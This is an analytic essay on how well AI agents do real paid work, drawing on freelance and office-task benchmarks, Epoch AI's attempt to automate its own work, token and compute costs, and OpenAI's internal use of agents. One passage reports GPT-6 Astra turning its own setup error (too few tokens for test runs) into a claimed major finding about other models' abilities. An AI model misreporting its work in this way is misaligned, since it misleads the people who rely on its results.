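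This works reasonably well for coding. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The agents finished in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe a piece of music or playtest a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. Success seems to depend on whether an agent can do that kind of work at all. The result is somewhat noisy, because Fable 5 had only 38 successes, an average of fewer than eight per group if the projects are sorted into five groups by length. Still, it is a reason to be wary of forecasts that use a trend in software tasks to predict when AI will do month-long jobs of every kind.

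### Office and professional work

Two other benchmarks cover the reports, spreadsheets and legal questions that the Remote Labor Index mostly leaves out. OpenAI's GDPval takes its tasks from occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a client. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, tests the work of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Brand and Burnham compared all three in February 2026, several generations of models ago:

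| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 480, from three professions | 240 freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Who grades | Experts, against a professional's work | An AI, against a list of facts | People, against the freelancer's work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 30% (Opus 4.6) | 4% (Opus 4.6) |

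Experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work on 60% of GDPval tasks and called it a tie on another 14%, for a total of 74%. This does not show that AI could do three quarters of office work at the time, because each task either supplies the information the worker needs or expects the worker to find it on the web, and none requires asking a client to clarify a request. About 5% of the tasks ask for a forecast of a period that is now in the past, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

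APEX-Agents is deliberately messier, so the agent has to find what it needs among duplicate files, half-finished projects and material about other clients. Its tasks take people the least time of the three, yet models did much worse on them than on GDPval. The comparison is imperfect because Mercor's experts also revised their tasks to make them harder for models. Using an AI grader is less of a problem here than on the freelance projects, since most answers are short texts that the grader only has to check for particular facts.

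More recent models have been tested on GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 1 November 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes its 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. The best model on release day, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. These scores would be somewhat higher without the developers' safety filters, which block some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. SemiAnalysis chose difficult work in fields where it expects the most expensive models to be worth their price, and left out industries such as government and real estate, so the scores are a poor guide to how well agents would do the work of an average office.

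### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Freelance projects come with a brief, but employees often have to work out what the job requires. Researchers at Epoch AI therefore tested models on their own organisation's work in a series, the Epoch Automation Reports. In an earlier trial by their colleague Anson Ho, AI failed every task he gave it.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise the October test. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Graders then checked the results against a rubric listing what Epoch AI would require of an employee's work.

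Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch AI could safely hand over the task only if a model scored 100%, and Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

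The agents' mistakes were often errors of judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and given plenty of examples, but it made a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, while the human designer drew a simple one. Leading models did best on coding and data analysis, where the task was well defined. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, struggled even with these tasks.

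A model can score 65% on a rubric and still rarely complete a whole task. Suppose a task has twenty rubric items and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each. At 65% an item, it would meet all twenty about once in 5,500 attempts. At 95%, it would succeed 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. Real rubric items aren't independent, so the true odds at 65% are probably better. Still, scores could climb for years while people go on checking everything, and a small further gain could then let an employer hand over a lot of work at once.

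Epoch AI has already seen this on a small scale. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so the researchers dropped that task from the test and now partly automate it in their daily work. The published scores therefore leave out a task at which AI succeeded, which makes a noticeable difference with only 11 tasks from a single research organisation.

### Why the same models can solve open problems

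Models that fall short on open-ended office tasks can still do very well at mathematics and science. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's combined scale for mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics in the same month that it fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. Mowshowitz also quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who describes the model as "jagged AGI".

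The most important difference is probably that mathematicians can check a proof, often by computer. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent try. The chance that at least one of 500 tries succeeds is $1-(1-0.01)^{500}$, or about 99.3%, and a proof checker can pick out a correct proof. If the same model drew 500 bathroom plans, a person would have to inspect them all, because the AI judge isn't reliable enough. Automatic checking also supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning, so developers can give a model far more practice at proofs than at interior design.

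A mathematical conjecture is also self-contained, because everything a solver needs is in the statement or in published work. Epoch AI's designer, by contrast, knows what colleagues disliked about the last chart. A proof also doesn't have to suit a client's taste.

Software skills may be the easiest gap to close. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which models play the strategy game *Slay the Spire* by clicking on the screen. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model won 20%, against an estimated 85% for top human players. Games are a favourable case, though, because success is easy to check, as it is with proofs.

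Results differ even between technical subjects. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but Lee found that it trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on Epoch AI's software engineering scale.

AI agents also seem better at proving theorems than at freelance work partly because failures are counted differently. People hear about the famous problems AI solves but rarely about the ones it fails to solve, whereas the Remote Labor Index includes failures. A fair comparison would need the share of all attempted open problems that AI solves, which could still be quite low.

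### What a rise from 2.5% to 15.8% can tell an employer

The best agent failed on 84% of the freelance projects, but an agent that fails may still have done most of the work. A freelancer who spends five hours repairing a thirty-hour project saves 25 hours. Whether this saves money depends on the cost of each accepted project, including the cost of failed attempts. Newer models could probably beat the 15.8% success rate, since Fable 5 has had two successors since July and the top score on GDPx rose by more than half in under a month.

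The sixfold rise in nine months doesn't show that the rate will soon reach 100%. Working conditions changed over that period, and the comparison follows only the best model at each date. GPT-5.5, which the Center for AI Safety tested alongside Fable 5, managed less than half its score, and The Decoder notes that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, below much older systems. A sixfold rise is also easier from a low base. If the rate rose sixfold again, it would reach its ceiling within another nine months. If instead the odds of success grew by the same factor as before (about 7.3), the rate would be 58%. Two data points are too few to show which projection is more accurate, or whether the remaining projects are harder in some way that will slow progress.

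The benchmark itself is also open to some doubt. Only 10 of its 240 projects are public, and Epoch AI, which reviews benchmarks for quality, rates it "Not enough info".

Even a perfect score would not mean that AI could replace the people who do this work, because every project comes with a complete brief. The agent never has to negotiate it, handle a client who changes her mind or remember what the same client wanted last year. Brand and Burnham expect agents that score highly on such benchmarks to change these jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing the work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results. The number of people able to do those tasks would then limit how many agents a firm could usefully run.

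## What machine work costs and how much of it can be supplied

AI suppliers charge by the token, and that price can be converted into an hourly wage. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, did this when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The model generated 33 tokens a second, or 118,800 an hour, at up to $50 per million tokens. That comes to at most $5.94 an hour, compared with the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

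The $5.94 pays for an hour of one agent's running time, however much the agent gets done. Latent Space usually had 20 to 50 agents working in parallel under one main agent, which would cost about $120 to $300 an hour at the same rate. The $5.94 also covers only the tokens that the model writes, and agents read far more than they write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) treats 25,000 tokens read for every 1,000 written as typical of coding agents. The developer of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, charges $4 per million tokens written, but Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 25 million written tokens in this kind of work. That is $12 per million, three times the listed price, because it includes the cost of reading.

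Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same job. The newsletter *AI #172* quotes the computer scientist Dawn Song on Agents' Last Exam, a test her team built from projects that experts had completed. Claude Fable 5 cost about $15.70 a task, GPT-5.5 about $3.80 and Cursor's Composer 2.5 about $1.33, and Song put all three in the same performance group. An employer would learn little about that twelvefold difference from token prices. The more useful measure is the cost of each piece of work that a client accepts, which depends on how often the AI fails and how much it costs to detect the failures.

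### When trying the AI first saves money

Suppose a person would do a job for a price $h$. The operator gives it to an AI first, at a cost of $a$ for the attempt, and pays $v$ to have someone check the result. With probability $p$, the acceptance rate, the work is good enough. Otherwise the operator pays a person to do the whole job. The expected cost is

$$a + v + (1-p)\,h$$

and this is less than $h$ only if

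$$a + v < p\,h$$

The right-hand side is how much of the human price an attempt saves on average. The condition assumes that a failed attempt is worth nothing, the checker catches every failure, and nobody needs to check the person's work.

The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index cost about $600 each on average, so $h$ is $600. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 a project and Claude Opus 4.8 up to $50. If both models spent the full amount, Fable 5, with an acceptance rate of 15.8%, saved an average of $94.80 of human work per $150 attempt. Opus 4.8, at 8.3%, saved an average of $49.80 per $50 attempt, which is almost break-even.

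Checking the AI's work adds to the cost. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that a judge took 11.4 minutes on average to compare an AI's files with the freelancer's, and that two or three judges looked at each project. At $50 an hour, three such checks cost $28.50. The table adds a third case, in which the operator sends Fable 5 only the projects that seem to suit it.

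| | Fable 5, every project | Opus 4.8, every project | Fable 5, chosen projects (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt, at the cap | $150 | $50 | $150 |
| Acceptance rate | 15.8% | 8.3% | 50% |
| Human work saved per attempt | $94.80 | $49.80 | $300 |
| Gain before checking | −$55.20 | −$0.20 | +$150 |
| Gain after $28.50 of checking | −$83.70 | −$28.70 | +$121.50 |

The 50% in the last column is an assumption, though not an unreasonable one. Fable 5 succeeded on 38 of the 240 projects. If an operator could pick out 60 projects that included 30 of those successes, it would spend $10,710 on attempts and checks to save $18,000. Trying all 240 would cost $42,840 to save $22,800. Being selective would miss eight successes but leave the operator about $27,000 better off than trying every project.

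To choose which projects to give an agent, a buyer needs to know what it does well. In the 2025 tests, Mazeika and colleagues found that the successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation for advertisements and logos, report writing, and code for interactive charts. They also defined a measure called autoflation, the percentage by which AI cuts the cost of the whole set of projects when a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable method for each one. The measure excludes the cost of failed attempts and checking, so it describes a buyer who knows in advance which projects the AI will complete acceptably. If that buyer paid Fable 5's full $150 for each of its 38 successes, they would save about 12% of the total.

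Treating the caps as actual spending makes the AI look less economical than it was. The Center for AI Safety set them high enough that most projects would finish without reaching them. In 2025 the average attempt cost $2.34, and none reached $30. With $28.50 of checking, Fable 5 would break even on the full set of projects at $66.30 an attempt and Opus 4.8 at $21.30. Both may well have cost less than those amounts.

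Another simplification, multiplying an average acceptance rate by an average price, errs in the AI's favour because it assumes that the AI succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, but those projects were worth only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. If Fable 5's successes were skewed towards cheap projects to the same degree, each attempt would save about $45 of human work instead of $94.80. The skew may be smaller now, since the July results showed no drop in success on projects that take people longer.

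Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model this choice in general form. An organisation compares the full cost of a person and of an AI agent, including penalties for unreliability, rule breaches and reputational damage, and spreads the cost of training the AI over all its uses. The whole task goes to whichever is cheaper, unless the two costs are equal or a rule reserves a share for people. A gradual improvement in the AI can therefore cause an abrupt switch. With $178.50 of attempt and checking costs on a $600 job, the switch comes at an acceptance rate of just under 30%. A cost-minimising firm would give an AI none of these jobs at 29% and try it on all of them at 31%. The model is theoretical and is not tested on data from firms, and real managers would presumably take some time to notice that the AI had become cheaper.

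### When checking costs more than the work

On office tasks, checking a model's work can cost far more than producing it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on its benchmark, covers tasks that take a professional 404 minutes on average and cost $361. GPT-5's attempt cost about 76 cents, which made it 474 times cheaper than the professional before counting the cost of checking. An expert needed 109 minutes to assess a model's version, at a cost of $86.

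Experts preferred GPT-5's work 39% of the time. Trying it once on each task and having a professional redo the failures would therefore cost about $307 a task on average. Using the professional alone would cost $361, or 1.18 times as much. GPT-4o succeeded only 12.5% of the time, so using it made the work more expensive. Checking a model's work costs $86 a task, so even a free model would have to succeed on about 24% of tasks to save money. Cheaper tokens would hardly help, since halving GPT-5's price would save 38 cents a task, while halving the checking time would save $43.

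Patwardhan and colleagues also consider an operator that keeps asking the model until it gets acceptable work. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the expected cost is $(a+v)/p$, which makes the work 1.63 times cheaper with GPT-5. The expected cost is below $h$ exactly when $a + v$ is below $ph$, so whenever a single attempt is worth making, so is the next. But attempts at the same job aren't independent. If an agent can always do half of the jobs and never the other half, its acceptance rate is 50% on the first attempt and zero on every later one. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their calculation is, if anything, too harsh on the model, because a professional would improve the instructions after a failure and check the second version faster. That seems right when the model misunderstood the request, but better instructions won't help an agent that can't operate the necessary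 software.

They also counted an attempt as a success only when experts preferred it to a professional's work. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing work, they most often rated it "acceptable but subpar", so a less demanding client would save more. But they rated about 3% of the failures, or about 1.8% of all attempts, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a false diagnosis. If checkers missed one in ten of these catastrophic failures, an average loss of about $30,000 from each missed failure would cancel the $54 that GPT-5 saves on a typical task. A mistake in a tax filing or a drug dose could easily cost that much, though one in a sales brochure rarely would.

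### What an hour of human work costs from a machine

A better hourly rate is the AI's bill divided by the time a person would have needed for the same task. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), estimated such rates from a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grew as more was spent running it on software tasks. Each model's rate was lowest at a certain level of spending, beyond which returns diminished. These lowest rates ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer.

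Hourly costs were much higher near the limit of what a model could do. Grok 4's hourly cost rose to $13. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially with task length. If so, the gap between the jobs agents can do and the jobs worth giving them would keep growing.

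Ord's figures probably overstate the cost. METR only estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, based on an older, expensive one, and Ord warns that the estimates could be several times too high. Dividing the spending limit by the horizon is also doubtful, because the limit has to cover the longest tasks a model ever finishes, while the horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a limit of $40 lets a model complete a few eight-hour tasks, which raise its horizon to two hours. Dividing $40 by two gives $20 an hour, although the eight-hour tasks cost only $5 an hour.

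In a simpler example from Epoch AI's 2025 article on digital workers, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At $10 per million tokens, that cost $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. At Astra's top price, the same tokens would cost $5 to $50, and one agent would take between 50 minutes and more than eight hours to write them. An hour of Astra's time might therefore replace anywhere from a few minutes to more than an hour of an engineer's. Astra uses fewer tokens than its rivals, according to Latent Space, so its cost is probably towards the low end. In Latent Space's comparison, $100 of Astra over two days did the kind of work for which a junior engineer might charge $200 to $1,000 a day. Against the cheapest such engineer, more than 25% of Astra's work would have to be accepted for it to pay for itself,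 excluding the cost of checking.

The price of a fixed level of skill falls very fast. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given score on a test dropped by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the score. But the best models have become more expensive to use. GPT-5 cost $10 per million tokens in 2025, and a year later Astra cost up to five times as much. An operator can expect its costs to fall sharply if it needs only last year's level of skill, but it can't count on any fall if it always wants the best model available.

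### Seven million digital workers

In its article, Epoch AI also estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could run with GPT-5 in September 2025. It first estimated the model's daily token output in two ways, from OpenAI's chips and from its users' messages.

The calculation from chips runs as follows:

1. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100 chips. It used roughly 44% of that, or 480,000 H100 equivalents, to run models, and the rest for training and experiments.
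2. Chips running a language model achieve perhaps 5% to 30% of their rated speed. At that efficiency, these could do about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day.
3. GPT-5 probably uses 50 to 300 billion of its parameters to produce each token, with two operations for each parameter, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion operations.
4. Dividing the daily operations by the operations per token gives, in round numbers, 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

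Epoch AI based its calculation from messages on a projection that ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens each, including the model's reasoning, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Software that other companies build on OpenAI's models might add a quarter more, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined its two calculations into a median of 19 trillion. It found the result plausible because Google reported about 35 trillion a day, but this is weak support because Google's totals very likely include tokens read as well as written, as Epoch AI noted in 2026.

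Epoch AI then converted tokens into workers. It estimated that a person gets through 240,000 tokens in a working day, based on a thinking speed of about 380 words a minute. If one GPT-5 token were worth one human token, 19 trillion tokens would equal about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour of software work, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day, which lowers the total to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI weighed both conversions and arrived at a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

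The median estimate applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could do. It is more than three times the 2.1 million people who work for the world's largest employer, but less than 1% of the world's workforce. The calculation counts chips that were already serving ChatGPT's users, so they were not a reserve that OpenAI could have put to other work.

Other researchers have skipped tokens and compared chips with brains. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day, so OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would run roughly 100,000 brains, some 70 times fewer than the token-based estimate of 7 million. Epoch AI's article puts the gap at around 500 times, which doesn't follow from its own figures. Part of the gap comes from counting brains that work around the clock. Counting eight-hour workers instead gives about 350,000, just below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The rest could easily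 come from the figure for the brain, which is at best a guess, or from the tasks in question. A computer needs far less arithmetic to multiply numbers than the brain of someone multiplying them on paper, and a language model may have a similar advantage at translation or routine code.

### Why long jobs use up more of each chip

The estimate of 7 million digital workers is now over a year old. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its total computing power had grown 2.6 times. If OpenAI's capacity to run agents also grew 4.6 times, and its models still needed as many tokens for a day's work, the 7 million would have become about 32 million, with a range from 1.8 million to 1.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew at roughly this pace in 2024 and 2025, about fourfold a year.

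Capacity for agents grew faster because it depends on more than how fast chips do arithmetic. For each new token, a language model must fetch from memory both its parameters and its KV cache, a store of intermediate results for everything it has read and written in a session. It can fetch the parameters once for all the users it is serving at that moment, but each session has its own cache. The index behind the 4.6-fold figure, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists among its November reports, therefore rates chips on memory and communication speed as well as raw speed.

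Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch models Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The model's parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A session with 8,000 tokens of input adds a cache of about 0.28 gigabytes, and at 128,000 tokens the cache would be sixteen times larger, about 4.5 gigabytes. At that length, the caches of 112 agents would require as much memory traffic as the model's parameters. A longer session also takes more arithmetic, both to read the input and to relate each new token to everything before it.

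For all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, Epoch AI estimated these maximum outputs:

| Tokens read for each 1,000 written | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 (a typical request) | 20 billion |
| 25,000 (an average coding request) | 6 billion |
| 128,000 (a long agent session) | 500 million |

The same chips produce one-fortieth as many tokens in long sessions as in short ones. Kimi K2.6 scores about as well as GPT-5 did on Epoch AI's general index, so GPT-5's 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a day's work may serve as a rough conversion. These chips could run between 65 million and 650 million digital workers at 6 billion tokens a second, or between 5 million and 54 million at 500 million tokens a second. The size of an AI workforce therefore depends heavily on how much context each worker needs, and the jobs most like a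 skilled person's need the most.

### What limits a sudden expansion

A million more digital workers could need fairly little hardware. On Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI ran about 15 digital workers per H100 equivalent, so a million more would need around 69,000 H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, draws 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. The million workers would need about a tenth of that capacity, which would cost roughly $3.4 billion. But at the low end of Epoch AI's range for workers per H100 equivalent, they would need 1.2 million H100 equivalents, or nearly two sites like New Carlisle, at about $60 billion.

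Money alone would not produce more AI chips quickly. One company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the world's specialised AI chips, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. In 2025, production was limited less by processor manufacturing than by the supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced processor manufacturing. Taking processor production away from phones would not have yielded many more AI chips, because there was little memory or packaging left.

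The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Nine months is a long wait for an operator who needs capacity quickly, and companies that planned ahead have already claimed much of what the factories will make. Web Directions' *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, which summarises an interview with SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel, lists long-term contracts as an advantage in both price and access.

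Chips also need data centres and electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips drew over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. That is a small part of the world's electricity, but each site needs a lot of it in one place. Patel thinks that chips and memory have since overtaken power and buildings as the main constraint. In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic each had 2 to 2.5 gigawatts of capacity. He calculated that Anthropic would need another 4 gigawatts to support the revenue it was on course to add over the next ten months.

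When nearly every chip is busy, one operator can expand suddenly only if others use fewer. This happened on a small scale in 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes how Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run out faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate plans. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while the number of developers using its coding agent Codex rose to 4 million a week. A supplier that wanted to run a large workforce of its own could free up chips in the same way, by cutting off its customers, while anyone else would have to outbid those customers.

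### Why scarce chips keep prices above running costs

The delegation condition also implies that an operator would pay at most $ph - v$ for an attempt. Suppose an attempt costs a supplier $10 in chips and power. A law firm with a $600 job, an acceptance rate of 50% and $100 of checking would pay up to $200 for it. A marketing agency with a $100 job, the same acceptance rate and $20 of checking would pay up to $30. If there are enough chips for both, competition between suppliers can push the price down towards $10. If there are only enough for one, the law firm has to pay more than $30 to outbid the agency. The price then depends on what an attempt is worth to the customer who just misses out, rather than on the supplier's running cost.

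Actual margins fit this account, though the evidence is rough. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI sells its models' tokens for about twice what they cost to serve. Patel calculates from margins reported in the press that $60 billion of revenue at Anthropic requires $40 billion of computing. That $40 billion is rent, at about $10 billion a year per gigawatt, so it includes the profits of data-centre owners and chipmakers and is well above the cost of running the machines. Patel also argues that a chip is worth whatever its output will sell for. An old chip can therefore gain value when a better model that runs on it comes out, which is unusual for computer equipment.

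Scarcity may well get worse. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of tokens from a model of a given size grows 3.4-fold a year. Demand at current prices seems to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by Google's traffic and industry-wide totals, although nobody knows how much of that comes from small, cheap models. If both rates held, the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple each year. That can't go on for long, because prices would rise until some customers stopped buying or switched to smaller models.

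Switching to smaller models would limit the harm to most customers. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 was roughly nine months behind the best models. It costs $4 per million tokens, which Epoch AI takes to be close to the cost of serving it, so the price includes almost no scarcity premium. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. An operator whose work doesn't need the latest skills can therefore buy machine labour at close to its running cost, provided enough chips are left to run it.

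A laboratory with its own models and chips pays no such premium, but using them itself still has a cost. At a 50% margin, an agent that costs a customer $6 an hour costs the laboratory $3 to run, and the laboratory also gives up $3 of profit for each hour it keeps for itself. Its own workforce is cheaper only when it has chips it can't sell at full price, or when it values the work more than its customers do.

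## How one person directs and checks many AI workers

A laboratory that keeps chips for its own agents still needs people to direct those agents and judge the results. The best public data on this come from OpenAI, which has twice described how its research organisation uses coding agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the agents' total running time was below the staff's working time until June. By mid-August, the organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.

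OpenAI published a second report with the same main title on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the report's October average as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and says more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) covers the spending figures.

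| | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |
| Median researcher's daily use, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile of daily use | Over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |
| Unassisted success, tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Unassisted success, tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

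OpenAI doesn't pay list prices. If it sells tokens for about twice what they cost to serve, as Epoch AI guesses, the median researcher's agents cost it around $1,200 a day. Even at list prices, an agent-hour can cost far more than the $5.94 charged for an hour of writing by GPT-6 Astra. If a tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 of tokens a day and another four tenths at least $2,400, the average was at least $3,260, or about $70 for each of the 46 agent-hours. Most of the difference is presumably the cost of text that the agents read, though some researchers may also use more expensive models.

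Spending and running time are both very uneven. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (June 2026) found that the heaviest 1% of the company's daily users ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day.

### What the agents do and how often people step in

In January, OpenAI's researchers used agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code. By August, they also used agents heavily for technical help and monitoring training runs. But high-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose priorities and decided which results to pursue.

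Agents can reduce the demands on people's attention as well as add to them. OpenAI reports fewer posts in an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical support. Several teams that held office hours to help with experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them.

In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. OpenAI concluded that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The frequent interventions are compatible with that claim because the definition includes human direction, but the claim gives little indication of how many such systems one researcher can supervise.

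The rise in unassisted success from 23% to 46% may overstate how much the agents improved, because researchers were also learning what to delegate. Between August and mid-October, according to EconoTimes, agents succeeded without help on 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for running and serving models. A researcher who assigned equal numbers of each task would see a success rate of 52%. Assigning four monitoring tasks for every coding task would raise it to 68% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its figures.

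For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded, and it excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built for freelance projects rated new models far too highly. The error in OpenAI's figures is probably smaller, because research code is easier to check than freelance work such as a bathroom design, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure it.

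The researchers value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent was hypothetically willing to give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. But The Rundown AI reports that, in interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited those ideas to people. They said, however, that Codex had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

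### Why running time is not output

The 5.7 agent-workdays measure how long the agents ran. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says the same of the earlier figure of 3.1, which also counts subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for itself. A slower model adds more to the total than a faster one doing the same job.

In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The human method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of chip time on experiments, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain.

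Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although some components of the work are becoming automated. Automating one component can have little effect on the speed of a whole project. If writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project and agents make it ten times faster, the project still takes 73% of its former time, which makes it only 1.37 times as fast. The gain may be smaller if chips for experiments are the main constraint.

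DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic a few weeks later. He told the *Financial Times* in late November that AI systems helping to improve their successors had been a major factor in the quality and pace of the Gemini 4 releases (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The safety report covered the first of those models and the interview came after the fourth, so something may have changed in between. An interview remark is also weaker evidence than a formal assessment, though a company has reasons to be cautious in a safety report.

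The evidence from Anthropic points to a real acceleration in AI progress. METR had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even if the estimate is correct, a 1.9-fold speedup is much smaller than the growth in agents' running time, and it may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

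### How many agents one person can supervise

An operator has two separate limits, one on attention and one on how finely the work divides.

Suppose each hour of an agent's running time requires $r$ hours of a person's attention, counting the time to write instructions, answer questions and check the result. One person can then keep at most

$$N = \frac{1}{r}$$

agents running. Six minutes of attention per agent-hour gives ten agents, and thirty-six seconds would give a hundred. At OpenAI's October average of 5.7 agents, a researcher who did nothing else all day would have had about ten and a half minutes for each agent-hour. Most researchers had other work, so the attention they actually gave was presumably well below that, and subagents may have got none directly.

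Longer assignments let one person supervise more agents only if the human attention each assignment needs grows more slowly than its running time. An agent that works for ten hours and takes an hour to check needs six minutes of attention per hour of work, the same as an agent that works for one hour and takes six minutes to check.

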